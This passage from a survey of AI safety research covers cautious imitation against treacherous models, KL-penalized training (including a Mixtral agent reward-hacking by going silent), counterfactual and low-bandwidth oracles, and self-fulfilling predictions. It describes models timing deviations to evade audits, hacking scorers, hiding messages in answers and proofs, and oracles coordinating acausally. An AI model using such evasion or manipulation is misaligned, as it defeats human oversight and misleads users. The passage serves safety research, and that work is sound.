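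Kosoy sketched a way to make this precise for two actions, 0 and 1, and models that make definite predictions. The sketch assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign models together have at most ε. The system discards every model with a weight below δ, then adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts the alternative, the system gives the favoured answer; otherwise it asks for help.

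If the totals differ by more than ε, removing all the malign models would not change which is larger, so they did not decide the answer. If the totals are closer than that, asking removes about half of the remaining weight, which can happen only about log₂(1/ε) times before what remains is comparable to ε. After that each question removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so at most about ε/δ questions are left. The total is roughly

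log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

Christiano agreed that this settled the question for predictable mentors. For mentors whose choices involve chance, he expected the second term to become something like (ε/δ)², because malign models could shift probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious mistake.

In the table, ε is 2^(−10), or about 1 in 1,000, and the true model falls further behind. The table omits constant factors, and the times assume the mentor answers one question a minute without rest.

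| Bits by which δ falls short of ε | Questions, predictable mentor | Time needed | Questions if the second term is squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 minutes | 11 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 17 hours | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 years | about 1 trillion |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2,000 years | about 10^18 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 2 × 10^24 years | about 10^60 |

A difference of a few dozen bits between the lengths of the shortest intended model and the shortest treacherous one therefore matters a great deal. Christiano gave significant probability to a gap of 100 bits or more. He said that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would be surprising for the two lengths to be almost exactly the same.

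Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model is longer than the truthful one. It has to predict what the mentor would do and also determine when and how to deviate, so the part that predicts the mentor should be simpler by itself. Christiano answered that a part is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one. For example, agents in a simple universe could work out a detailed model of the mentor.

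Cohen also pointed out that one query is enough to stop a single malign model, however much weight it has, so the number of malign models matters more than their weight. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there must be around 2^100 treacherous models shorter than the intended one, since anyone can pad the first with meaningless bits. Cohen accepted this argument.

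Cohen and Christiano then disagreed about timing. A single query can refute every model that deviates at the same moment, and Cohen expected many treacherous models to choose the same important moments. Deviating at different moments would use up the queries the mentor is willing to answer and help whichever models were left, but no model gains from being refuted to help the others. Christiano thought competent models would still find good opportunities. If the mentor will answer only a billion questions and two billion such models exist, some of the two billion best opportunities must have at most a 50 percent chance of triggering a query.

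Cohen objected that the imitator doesn't ration its queries in advance, because a deviation itself triggers a query. Evan Hubinger suggested that malign models might all copy the mentor until the true model dropped out of the top set, and then deviate together. Cohen answered that with a small enough α the true model never drops out. The theorem supports his answer, but a small α also makes the imitator query more often.

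Another commenter worked through an example with 10 billion equally likely models. All but the true one have goals of their own, and they copy the mentor until the mentor is distracted and the AI can kill them. With α at 10^(−4), the top set has room for only 10,000 of the tied models, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, and the imitator kills the mentor. Lowering α to 10^(−11) puts all 10 billion in the top set, so the imitator asks the mentor first.

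The commenter added that in the first case, every query to the mentor after the killing returns no action, so the models that predict anything else lose their weight. The imitator still converges on the mentor's behaviour, which is now to do nothing.

Kosoy first thought a very large ε/δ would mean that we are probably in a malign simulation ourselves, which would make AI risk a minor concern by comparison. She withdrew this after accepting that a simulation can shorten the observer's bridge rule without describing the physics better. She then proposed a prior that draws the physics from the universal prior but draws the bridge rule at random from simple machines with many internal states. Every hypothesis would then receive about the same penalty for its bridge rule, so simulators would lose their advantage.

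Christiano found this approach frightening, since an attacker could exploit any gap between the prior people write down and the one they should have used. Kosoy answered that most flaws in a prior would help the true model and the malign ones about equally, because attackers who evolved in universes that a flaw favours would tend to share that flaw and would target similar universes.

Cautious imitation could also be used in amplification, where one question may lead to more than a billion calls to a model of a human. Christiano thought that limiting the extra risk to a fraction ε would take at least on the order of 1/ε queries, and that a tree of N calls might need an ε as small as 1/N. In that case, a tree of a billion calls would require at least about a billion human answers before the guarantee covered it. He also worried about many systems stopping to ask for help at once. Kosoy suggested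 starting with a single AI project that researches how to organize the rest.

### Whether neural networks can do this

Training a neural network normally produces one model, not a weighted list of models. Hubinger compared training to picking the single most probable model, which gives no protection if that model is deceptive. The cautious imitator's safety depends on keeping many models, so that it asks for help when the true one disagrees with the others. Hubinger thought it would be very hard to recover such a list from training, since training finds the models that are easiest to reach, not all the models that fit the data.

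Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and treating them as the top set. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. If every network makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to trigger a query. Another commenter made the same point in terms of realizability, saying that nothing guarantees that even one network in the group is right about the mentor. Cohen agreed that such groups may share errors and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

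The computation required is another obstacle. Christiano noted that a network that computes one hypothesis at a time might need about ε/δ times as much computation to consult every serious rival. A gap of 20 bits would then multiply the computation for each decision by about a million.

Kosoy proposed training a single network to decide when to ask for help. It would practise on invented environments drawn from a simplicity prior. It would be rewarded for good predictions, penalized for confident mistakes, and given nothing when it asked for help. Malign agents inside the network would have no information about the real world during practice, so they could not tell when to attack. Testing the network on n such environments would reduce its chance of failure to about 1/n.

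This argument holds only if the real world resembles a draw from the same prior. Hubinger expected any useful system to see real text and be able to work out from it whether it was in training. He also doubted that training on invented environments would produce a system that could act in the real world. Kosoy replied that a network capable of a well-timed false prediction must already contain the knowledge that the prediction is false. Kosoy argued that an equally powerful training process should therefore be able to find a network that uses this knowledge to abstain, but the two did not settle the point.

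### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

An imitator of humans will not do much better than humans, so developers usually train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original imitator (the base policy). Cohen and colleagues explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this penalty is unreliable when the base policy is Bayesian and the reward is not quite what people want.

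The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the base policy. If an observer watches an agent follow the new policy without knowing which of the two it is following, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for the new policy that the observer would expect to collect. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the new policy always takes an action that the base policy takes with a probability of one in a million, that action adds 13.8 nats to the divergence.

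Such a penalty doesn't remove rare behaviour if the reward for it is high enough. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard formula for the best policy:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the base policy's probability for an output y, R(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, an output whose reward is 1 higher than the alternatives becomes about 485 million times more likely relative to them. If the base policy gave it one chance in a million, the new policy almost always produces it. Only an output with a probability of exactly zero is out of reach.

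A mentor may give a dangerous action a probability of zero, but a Bayesian imitator almost never does, because it can't be certain what the mentor would do in a situation it has never seen. If an agent is penalized for diverging from the imitator, one that behaves identically to the imitator gets no penalty. But its divergence from the mentor, by the same measure, is infinite if it ever does something the mentor never would.

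The main theorem puts a number on this for an imitator that uses the universal prior. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time a certain message arrives, and suppose that it happens now. For any level of expected utility v below the best possible, some policy does better than v while keeping

KL < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

Here K is the length of the shortest program, U is the agent's utility function, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The formula does not depend on how safely the mentor behaves.

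The proof pairs every hypothesis about the mentor with a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts reward-seeking behavior from then on. The terms in the formula account for the extra bits needed to specify the variant. Since E has never happened, the variants have predicted as well as the original hypotheses, and their relative weight still depends only on those extra bits. If the exception takes 40 bits, the variants hold about one trillionth of the weight, too little to affect an ordinary forecast. But an agent with a budget of 28 nats can still behave exactly as they predict, because the switch uses up budget only once and the agent then collects reward for the rest of its life.

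This can happen even if no hypothesis contains malign agents, because the reward-seeking agent supplies the goal. The agent needs only copies of the mentor with a simple exception, which are harmless in a pure predictor because they are longer than the original.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event yet to occur takes more bits to describe, but the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse, because optimization would then increase the probability of only the reward-maximizing actions, even if the base policy imitated the mentor perfectly.

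Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's reply as positive. The unmodified model was also the base policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation (tokens are the short pieces of text that such models process). Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats, and four had a budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

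With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward, so it was worth repeating. The teacher used much of its 20 nats early in the conversation to establish the silence. Continuing it then took almost none, because a language model assigns high probability to continuing a pattern. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it changed its behavior in the same way but less successfully.

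A policy within 10 nats of the real data should not do anything much rarer than 1 in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so the agent was probably much further from the humans than from the model of them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified model to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time.

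When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average KL per token was lower. Developers who track only the average could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour.

The experiment supports the part of the argument in which an agent exploits a simple pattern that the imitator can't rule out. It does not test the theorem's requirement that a powerful agent's best strategies be simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with the reward it earns. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian reasoner, and an unresponsive teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe.

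The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator from 2021 as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns it, so while the true model is in that set, no action gets a higher probability than the mentor would give it. A policy's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the mentor. If the policy might take an action that the mentor would never take, the divergence is infinite, so no finite KL limit allows it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

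The budget still has to be small. Even if the base policy were the mentor's own, a budget of 20 nats would let the agent always do something that the mentor does once in 485 million cases.

If the top models disagree completely, every action has a probability of zero and the agent can do nothing within its budget. It then has to stop and ask the mentor, so it again depends on queries. The restriction also limits how far the agent can surpass humans, and Cohen and colleagues hope only for "decently-superhuman" performance. They could not test the cautious imitator because they had no tractable way to build it. A group of separately trained networks might be a step towards a tractable version, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

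## Oracles rewarded only when their answers go unread

An imitator that calls in a trusted human when its hypotheses disagree needs a human who knows what to do. But people often consult an oracle, an AI system that acts only by answering questions, because nobody knows the answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs meant to stop an oracle from manipulating readers through its answers.

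The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle rewarded in the usual way would give that answer.

### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

1. The users ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle answers with a number o.

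2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. This happens rarely, say on 1 percent of occasions.

3. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until it can measure F, then rewards the oracle according to how close o came.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

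where E is the erasure and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Writing 𝔼 for expected value, the oracle can then expect a reward of

−P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (o − 𝔼[F | E])²]

The variance doesn't depend on o, because nobody reads o when E happens. The best answer is therefore 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given that the answer goes unread. The oracle gains nothing from manipulation, since its answer can influence readers only when the reward is zero.

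Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When an erasure hid the forecast from investors, company i earned 26 − i. When investors could read the forecast, the company earned 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on erased forecasts went to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it was forecasting what each company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast.

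The design restricts what people can ask. An answer about whether a medical treatment works is informative only if people test the treatment after an erasure. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answers a question from Christiano by showing that a plain sequence predictor can use the counterfactual design without a utility function. An idealized predictor can therefore use the scheme. In the variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. As a result, no answers are lost to real erasures, but no erased answer is ever compared with an outcome.

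### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list, and people always read it. The designers leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. If the list L contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, a suitable reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

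Here the answer can affect the outcome that decides the reward, as a stock tip may push up a share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the best once people know it. They also require the oracle to care only about the reward for its current answer, since otherwise it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

In a later simulation by Armstrong, the answer 2.5 represented a way to hack the scoring. An oracle that could try 101 values between −5 and 5 found this hack and then used it every time. An oracle restricted to the 11 whole numbers in that range never found it, because 2.5 was not one of them.

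### Erasure as random selection of training data

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) describes the counterfactual oracle in machine learning terms. The oracle is a supervised learner that never stops learning, and an erasure just means that the current question has become a training example. The oracle's answer to that question stays in a protected buffer while the world produces the correct label, so the answer cannot influence the label.

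Christiano had described the same procedure under the name counterfactual oversight. He stressed that training examples are chosen after the learner has answered, in a way it can't predict. The learner therefore can't tell training questions from the rest, so if it behaves well on the training questions, it should behave well on the others. This rules out a hypothesis that recognizes training questions and answers only those correctly. But the guarantee is statistical, so it still allows a bad answer on a single question, and that question may matter more than all the others.

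Alex Turner objected in the comments that the score comes from a physical machine, which the oracle might hack. Dai came to think this was a harder problem than he had assumed. A model that minimizes its real error and one that minimizes the number the machine outputs behave identically in every training episode where no hacking occurs, so telling them apart would require looking inside them.

Dai also lists malign simulators among the problems the design leaves unsolved. As in Matolcsi's story, simulators could influence the oracle on the real Earth, here by changing the training signal in their simulations at a chosen point. Partly for this reason, Dai considers it misleading to call the design safe.

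The reward formula can't prevent this because it removes only the oracle's own reason to manipulate anyone. The agents in a malign hypothesis don't collect the oracle's reward, and they want to influence the people who read the answer. Even a perfectly honest oracle will pass on their forecast of F if their hypothesis has enough weight.

### How much the erasures catch

Erasure still helps against malign hypotheses because it works as a random audit. If 1 percent of answers are erased and checked, a hypothesis that always deviates will have an average of 99 false answers read before one is checked. A hypothesis that deviates only once has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection.

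| Number of false answers | Chance that no erasure hits any of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent |
| 69 | 50 percent |
| 300 | 5 percent |

To catch a single false answer with 99 percent probability, the users would have to erase 99 percent of all answers. Even then, the audit wouldn't give them a correct answer to the question, and they couldn't simply ask it again.

The agents also have an incentive to deviate when the stakes are high. Suppose they lose all their later opportunities, worth V, if they fail a check, and gain G if people read a false answer. Deviating benefits them on average if 0.99 G exceeds 0.01 V, which means G must be more than about 1 percent of V. The audit deters agents from using their influence on trivial questions, but a request to design a successor AI could easily exceed that threshold.

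The limit on total error also becomes weaker, because a counterfactual oracle learns only from erased answers, so only errors in those answers count toward the limit. If 1 percent of answers are erased and the limit is 100 confident errors, the oracle can make about 10,000 such errors on average before reaching it, and people will read about 9,900 of them.

People also can't easily score the answers they read. In the experiment with the companies, the network could correctly predict a profit of 6 if nobody read its forecast, and the company could still earn 7.8 after people read it. So when events contradict a forecast that people have read, they can't easily tell whether the forecast was malign or whether reading it changed the outcome. This is less of a problem when the answer could hardly have affected the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather, and such questions would let people check far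 more than 1 percent of the answers.

### Erasure as evidence

The oracle conditions on E, the event that its answer is erased unread, so the erasure itself can change the weights of its hypotheses. Conditioning on E can multiply the probability of malign hypotheses by at most 1/P(E), which is 100 if erasure has a 1 percent chance. A fairly common erasure is therefore safer than a rare and physically strange one, and it is also a better audit.

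A well-randomized erasure usually raises the odds of malign hypotheses by much less than the maximum factor of 100. If those hypotheses also assign it a probability of 1 percent, the odds don't change. A hypothesis that assigns erasure a probability of one half loses nearly half its odds each time an answer isn't erased, provided that the oracle counts this as data. Twenty unerased answers in a row would cut its odds by a factor of almost a million. Simulators could still make an erasure certain on one important occasion, but this would raise their odds for that answer by at most a factor of 100.

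Randomizing erasures limits only how much an erasure can change the weight of the simulators' hypothesis. The simulators can tell erased episodes from read ones, since they control both. They could let erasures happen at the normal rate, reproduce every ordinary outcome, and falsify F only after one important answer is erased. That erasure would be no evidence for their hypothesis, but the hypothesis would still give a false forecast conditional on the erasure. If the hypothesis already had most of the weight before the question was asked, it would determine the oracle's answer.

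The random device also has to be unpredictable. If a hypothesis could predict that the device would not erase the current answer, it could forecast anything without risk, because its forecast for the case of an erasure would never be checked. It could then pass every check by answering truthfully whenever it predicted an erasure. Drawing from a secure source of randomness only after the oracle has answered prevents this. Christiano doubted that ordinary training would ever need such a precaution, but it is plausibly necessary for a check against agents who look for patterns in the random numbers.

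It also matters what the world is like when the answer is erased. Erasure by a power failure implies that the power has failed, whereas erasure by a random bit implies almost nothing about the share price. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on the exact counterfactual and on how the model represents it, and the counterfactuals that people have some idea how to implement are less safe than others they don't know how to implement.

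Requiring several erasures at once can make the condition for reward extremely improbable. In *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Evan Hubinger suggested using a counterfactual oracle for amplification. After an erasure, a human would answer the question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and the oracle's reward would depend on how well it had predicted the human's answer. Dai worried that the oracle might slant its subanswers to make the human more predictable. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only if all the subanswers were erased too. But with ten subquestions and an independent 1 percent chance of erasing each answer, that would happen once in 10^22 cases, leaving almost no limit on how far the odds can move. Dai pointed out that people would also have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand.

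A hostile AI in our own future could exploit erasures without any simulation. One contest entrant proposed having the oracle predict a useful message that people would commit to writing to their past selves if the oracle stayed silent for a week. The entrant then warned against the idea, because a hostile AI that arises during the silent week could write the message itself. If oracles' forecasting periods overlap, the message could pass from one to the next and reach people decades before the AI would have existed. Dai noted that such an AI would have to be willing to accept a loss in its own world for the sake of a world where the erasure never happened.

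### Oracles that coordinate without communicating

Armstrong's *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes another failure. Two counterfactual oracles each include in their answer, perhaps in the last few digits, a design for an AI that would give the other oracle maximal reward. They never exchange a message, but each reasons that because they think alike, its own cooperation means the other will cooperate too. Philosophers call this acausal trade because neither oracle's choice causes the other's.

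The deal works because the erasures are independent. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being erased, people still read the second oracle's answer 99 percent of the time when the first oracle's answer is erased and scored. The AI built from the second answer can then set F to whatever the first oracle forecast. Low-bandwidth oracles can do something similar by each supplying a small piece of the AI's design.

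Building oracles that consider only what their own answers cause, an approach called causal decision theory, is a partial fix. Two such oracles would not trade with each other, but another organization might run a less careful oracle that commits itself to the manipulative answer. Once our oracle works this out, the manipulative answer earns it more too, so purely causal reasoning leads it to give that answer.

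Armstrong's own fix has two steps. First, the oracle assumes that it and anything reasoning exactly as it does will give a default answer, such as a blank, and works out how the other oracle would respond. A blank offers the other oracle nothing, so the other should answer honestly. The first oracle then holds that response fixed and picks its own best answer, which is also the honest one.

Armstrong lists several weaknesses. The other oracle can profit by pretending that it will give the manipulative answer whatever happens, and our oracle has to recognize the pretense. An agent that reasons this way also misses beneficial deals, so it would want to replace itself with one that reasons differently. And the oracle must know which oracle it is. A commenter objected that a distant superintelligence could be simulating the oracle's surroundings, in which case nothing identifies the box its makers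 mean. The commenter added that telling the oracle in the question to ignore simulated worlds would not help, because the simulations could contain the same instruction.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that such failures don't require a bargain. Suppose one oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, each for a world without itself. Both could output numbers that encode the same hostile AI, which would then manipulate shares and crops to produce those numbers. Each forecast would be correct given the other. The commenter proposed that each oracle assume that every computation sharing its logical structure returns a blank, so that each would forecast a world without any of them.

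Oracles that trade with each other pursue reward themselves and need at least one real partner, whereas a malign hypothesis can corrupt a single predictor that has no goals and no partner. Armstrong considered it safe to run oracles one at a time, with no overlap between the periods in which they can earn reward, although the oracle would still have to be sure that it was not in a simulation. Running oracles this way does not remove a malign hypothesis, and a better prior would not stop two reward-seeking oracles from trading. The two problems overlap if several oracles use the same prior, because the same simulated agents may then control all of them and supply matching pieces of a message.

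### Short lists, checkable answers and stopping

An oracle that picks its answer from a list of |L| options conveys at most log₂|L| bits. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, a choice among 32 carries 5, and a choice among a million research projects carries about 20. If people would react to an answer the same way had it been picked at random from the list, a captured oracle can make any outcome at most |L| times as likely as a random pick would. For example, if a random choice among 32 projects leads to disaster once in a million cases, agents who control the oracle can raise that to at most 32 in a million.

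The limit doesn't help if one of the answers is already dangerous. Choosing between "switch it on" and "leave it off" takes only one bit, but a random choice could be a disaster half the time. A list is safe against capture only if people would accept its worst entry, which is plausible when they are choosing which grant to fund first. The bits also add up over repeated questions. Ten choices among 32 answers carry 50 bits, enough to pick one sequence out of about 10^15.

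Armstrong and O'Rourke advise users to check each partial answer before asking for the next. Suppose users trust messages of up to 5 bits but need 10. If they can check the first half of the answer by itself, they can safely ask one oracle for that half and then another for the rest. Otherwise, two oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message. The early check also helps against a malign hypothesis, because it tests the false half before anyone acts on the whole answer.

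Some questions, such as which research project deserves funding, have no obvious correct answer even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in their results. This allows a check within the episode, but only after the money is spent. Malign agents could also pick a project that looks good at the end of the year but causes harm later.

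Mathematical proofs have the advantage that a program can verify them. But when an entrant in the *Contest* assumed that a correct formal proof could not hide a message, Armstrong replied that he could easily hide one by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. Another participant proposed accepting only the shortest proof, together with a proof that it is the shortest. Only the checking program would see this second proof. This leaves the author far less freedom, but finding the shortest proof may be much harder than finding any proof, and checking the logic doesn't show whether it is wise to publish the theorem.

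The questions that did best in the contest are harder to check. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the strongest ideas for a counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult work by having it report what humans would have achieved. Dai, for example, suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum if nobody saw the oracle's answer. After an erasure, an automated system can compare the forecast with the real posts. When people read the forecast, they can't check whether anyone would have written those posts, and a post that misleads its readers may look much like a good one.

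Another contest entry tried to limit a hostile minority's influence on the answer by using ideas from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics that reveal little about any individual. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 percent of the worlds that the oracle considers, and people ask only whether a line of research has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If the oracle says yes, the chance in the remaining worlds is above 19.2 percent, and if it says no, that chance is at most 20.2 percent. The hostile AI can therefore change the answer only if that chance is close to 20 percent. A malign hypothesis with 1 percent of the weight has equally little influence, but one with 97 percent would decide the answer to almost any such question.

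Users can also withdraw an oracle the first time an erased answer proves badly wrong. This stops a hypothesis that always deviates from doing further harm, but only after users have received an average of 99 false answers. A hypothesis that can do its harm with one false answer will probably never trigger the rule. Ordinary mistakes will trigger it, so users need a way to investigate failures and a reason to trust the replacement oracle.

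Participants in the contest found that stopping was more useful against messages from the future. If an oracle forecasts N days ahead, people should stop using such oracles for N days after every erasure. A hostile AI that arises during that period then can't use a later oracle to pass its message to an earlier one. With erasures at 1 percent, the interruptions would be rare, and the entrant who had raised the problem suggested insuring against their cost. The rule blocks messages relayed from one oracle to another, but a hostile AI that arises within the N days can still reach the people who asked the original question.

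## Captured predictions and self-fulfilling predictions

A forecast can do great harm even if no malign agent influenced it. When a trusted predictor reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Agents in a malign hypothesis might choose the same forecast to make the bank fail. But a remedy for one problem can fail to fix the other, because capture depends on how much weight the predictor gives its hypotheses, while a self-fulfilling prediction depends on how people react to the answer.

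### A forecast of a bank run

A performative prediction influences the outcome it describes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied models whose predictions people act on, so that the model partly determines the data later used to test it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

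Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes 30 percent, the probability of a run is 24.6 percent. If it publishes 70 percent, the probability is 71.8 percent. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is accurate once people have read it. This bank has stable fixed points at 10 and 90 percent and an unstable one at 60 percent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a model's predictions change its surroundings and developers then retrain it on the new data. If the newspaper keeps updating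 its forecast in this way, a forecast that starts below 60 percent falls towards 10, and one that starts above 60 rises towards 90.

Even if the probability of a bank run would be 5 percent with no published forecast, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would both be accurate once people had read them. The state of the bank therefore does not determine a single accurate forecast.

Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* (2019) has a starker example. A donor has written a cheque for £1 million and asks the recipient to predict the gift. If the donor then gives £1 less than predicted, with a minimum of zero, the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor gives £1 more than predicted, up to a maximum of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case.

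Armstrong concedes that real donors rarely behave like this. He expects a forecast to have much effect only if it suggests a new course of action. For example, a company owner who hears a forecast of zero profit might give up and close the company, which would make the forecast true.

### How a predictor settles on an answer

Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about whether a powerful general predictor would make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer is just the observation it expects. The probability of the observation given the answer is then the probability of an event given itself, which is always 1. If a predictor conditioned on its own answer in this way, it would rate every answer as correct, so it could not use accuracy to choose between answers.

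John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubts that a predictor would reason like this, because it does not have its answer while it is still computing it, and because current learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. One commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to predict the world and to model itself than if it stores separate machinery for each.

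Another commenter traced the disagreement to the training method. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past records cannot change those records, so it gains nothing from self-fulfilling answers. But if developers let the predictor make forecasts, wait for the outcomes and keep whatever predicts well, they will tend to select models that find fixed points. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that economic competition could apply similar pressure.

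A predictor can make self-fulfilling predictions without knowing that it is the one making the forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that merely believes a certain machine's predictions always seem to come true. A commenter on Maxwell's post described a simpler case, in which a learner estimates how often A and B happen and predicts each at that rate. When it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time and B happens 1 percent of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. If the learner predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5 percent of the time, so the learner raises its estimate slightly, and this repeats until it predicts only B. The learner has no goal and nobody prefers B, but the learner ends up there because predictions of B come true one percentage point more often than predictions of A.

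Armstrong worries that a more capable predictor could gradually learn to manipulate people by finding which ordinary forecasts are self-confirming. In his most extreme example, the predictor forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The owner converts the digits to letters, reads "SUPERINT", and builds a superintelligence, which then produces exactly that profit. The predictor might choose this number only because it is self-confirming, without aiming to create a superintelligence.

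### Why accuracy does not guarantee honesty

A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. If a forecaster reports probability p for "yes" on a yes-or-no question, the quadratic score is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus p² + (1 − p)². If the forecast is a fixed point, meaning that reporting p makes the true probability p, its expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which rises as p approaches 0 or 1.

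In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the fixed points at 10 and 90 percent both score 0.82, and the one at 60 percent scores 0.52. The rule therefore rewards predictable outcomes but gives a safe bank the same score as a failing one. Announcing a run with certainty makes the probability of a run 94.6 percent and gives the highest available expected score, 0.892. If forecasts are scored by log-loss instead, the best forecast is about 97 percent, which makes the probability of a run about 94 percent.

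Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate, even if the forecast has little influence and there is only one fixed point. Suppose a forecast of p gives an event a probability of 0.64 + 0.2p. The only fixed point is 80 percent, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.68. A forecast of 90 percent raises the event's probability to only 82 percent, but its expected score is 0.692. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore report 90 percent, although 80 percent would have been exactly right. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that if the influence function is chosen at random, under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

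They also limit the error. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |p − 1/2|

where L is the most that the event's probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. In the example, L is 0.2 and the forecast is 90 percent, so the limit is 8 percentage points, which is exactly the error. If L is below 1, the forecast's distance from the fixed point is at most L/(1 − L) times |p − 1/2|, here 10 points.

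For yes-or-no questions, a specially chosen scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

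Training methods that hold the outcomes fixed while they improve the forecast tend towards fixed points. The one they reach depends on details such as the starting point, so the predictor does not select it for a purpose. It may still be a bad one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which such methods converge to the model with the greatest loss.

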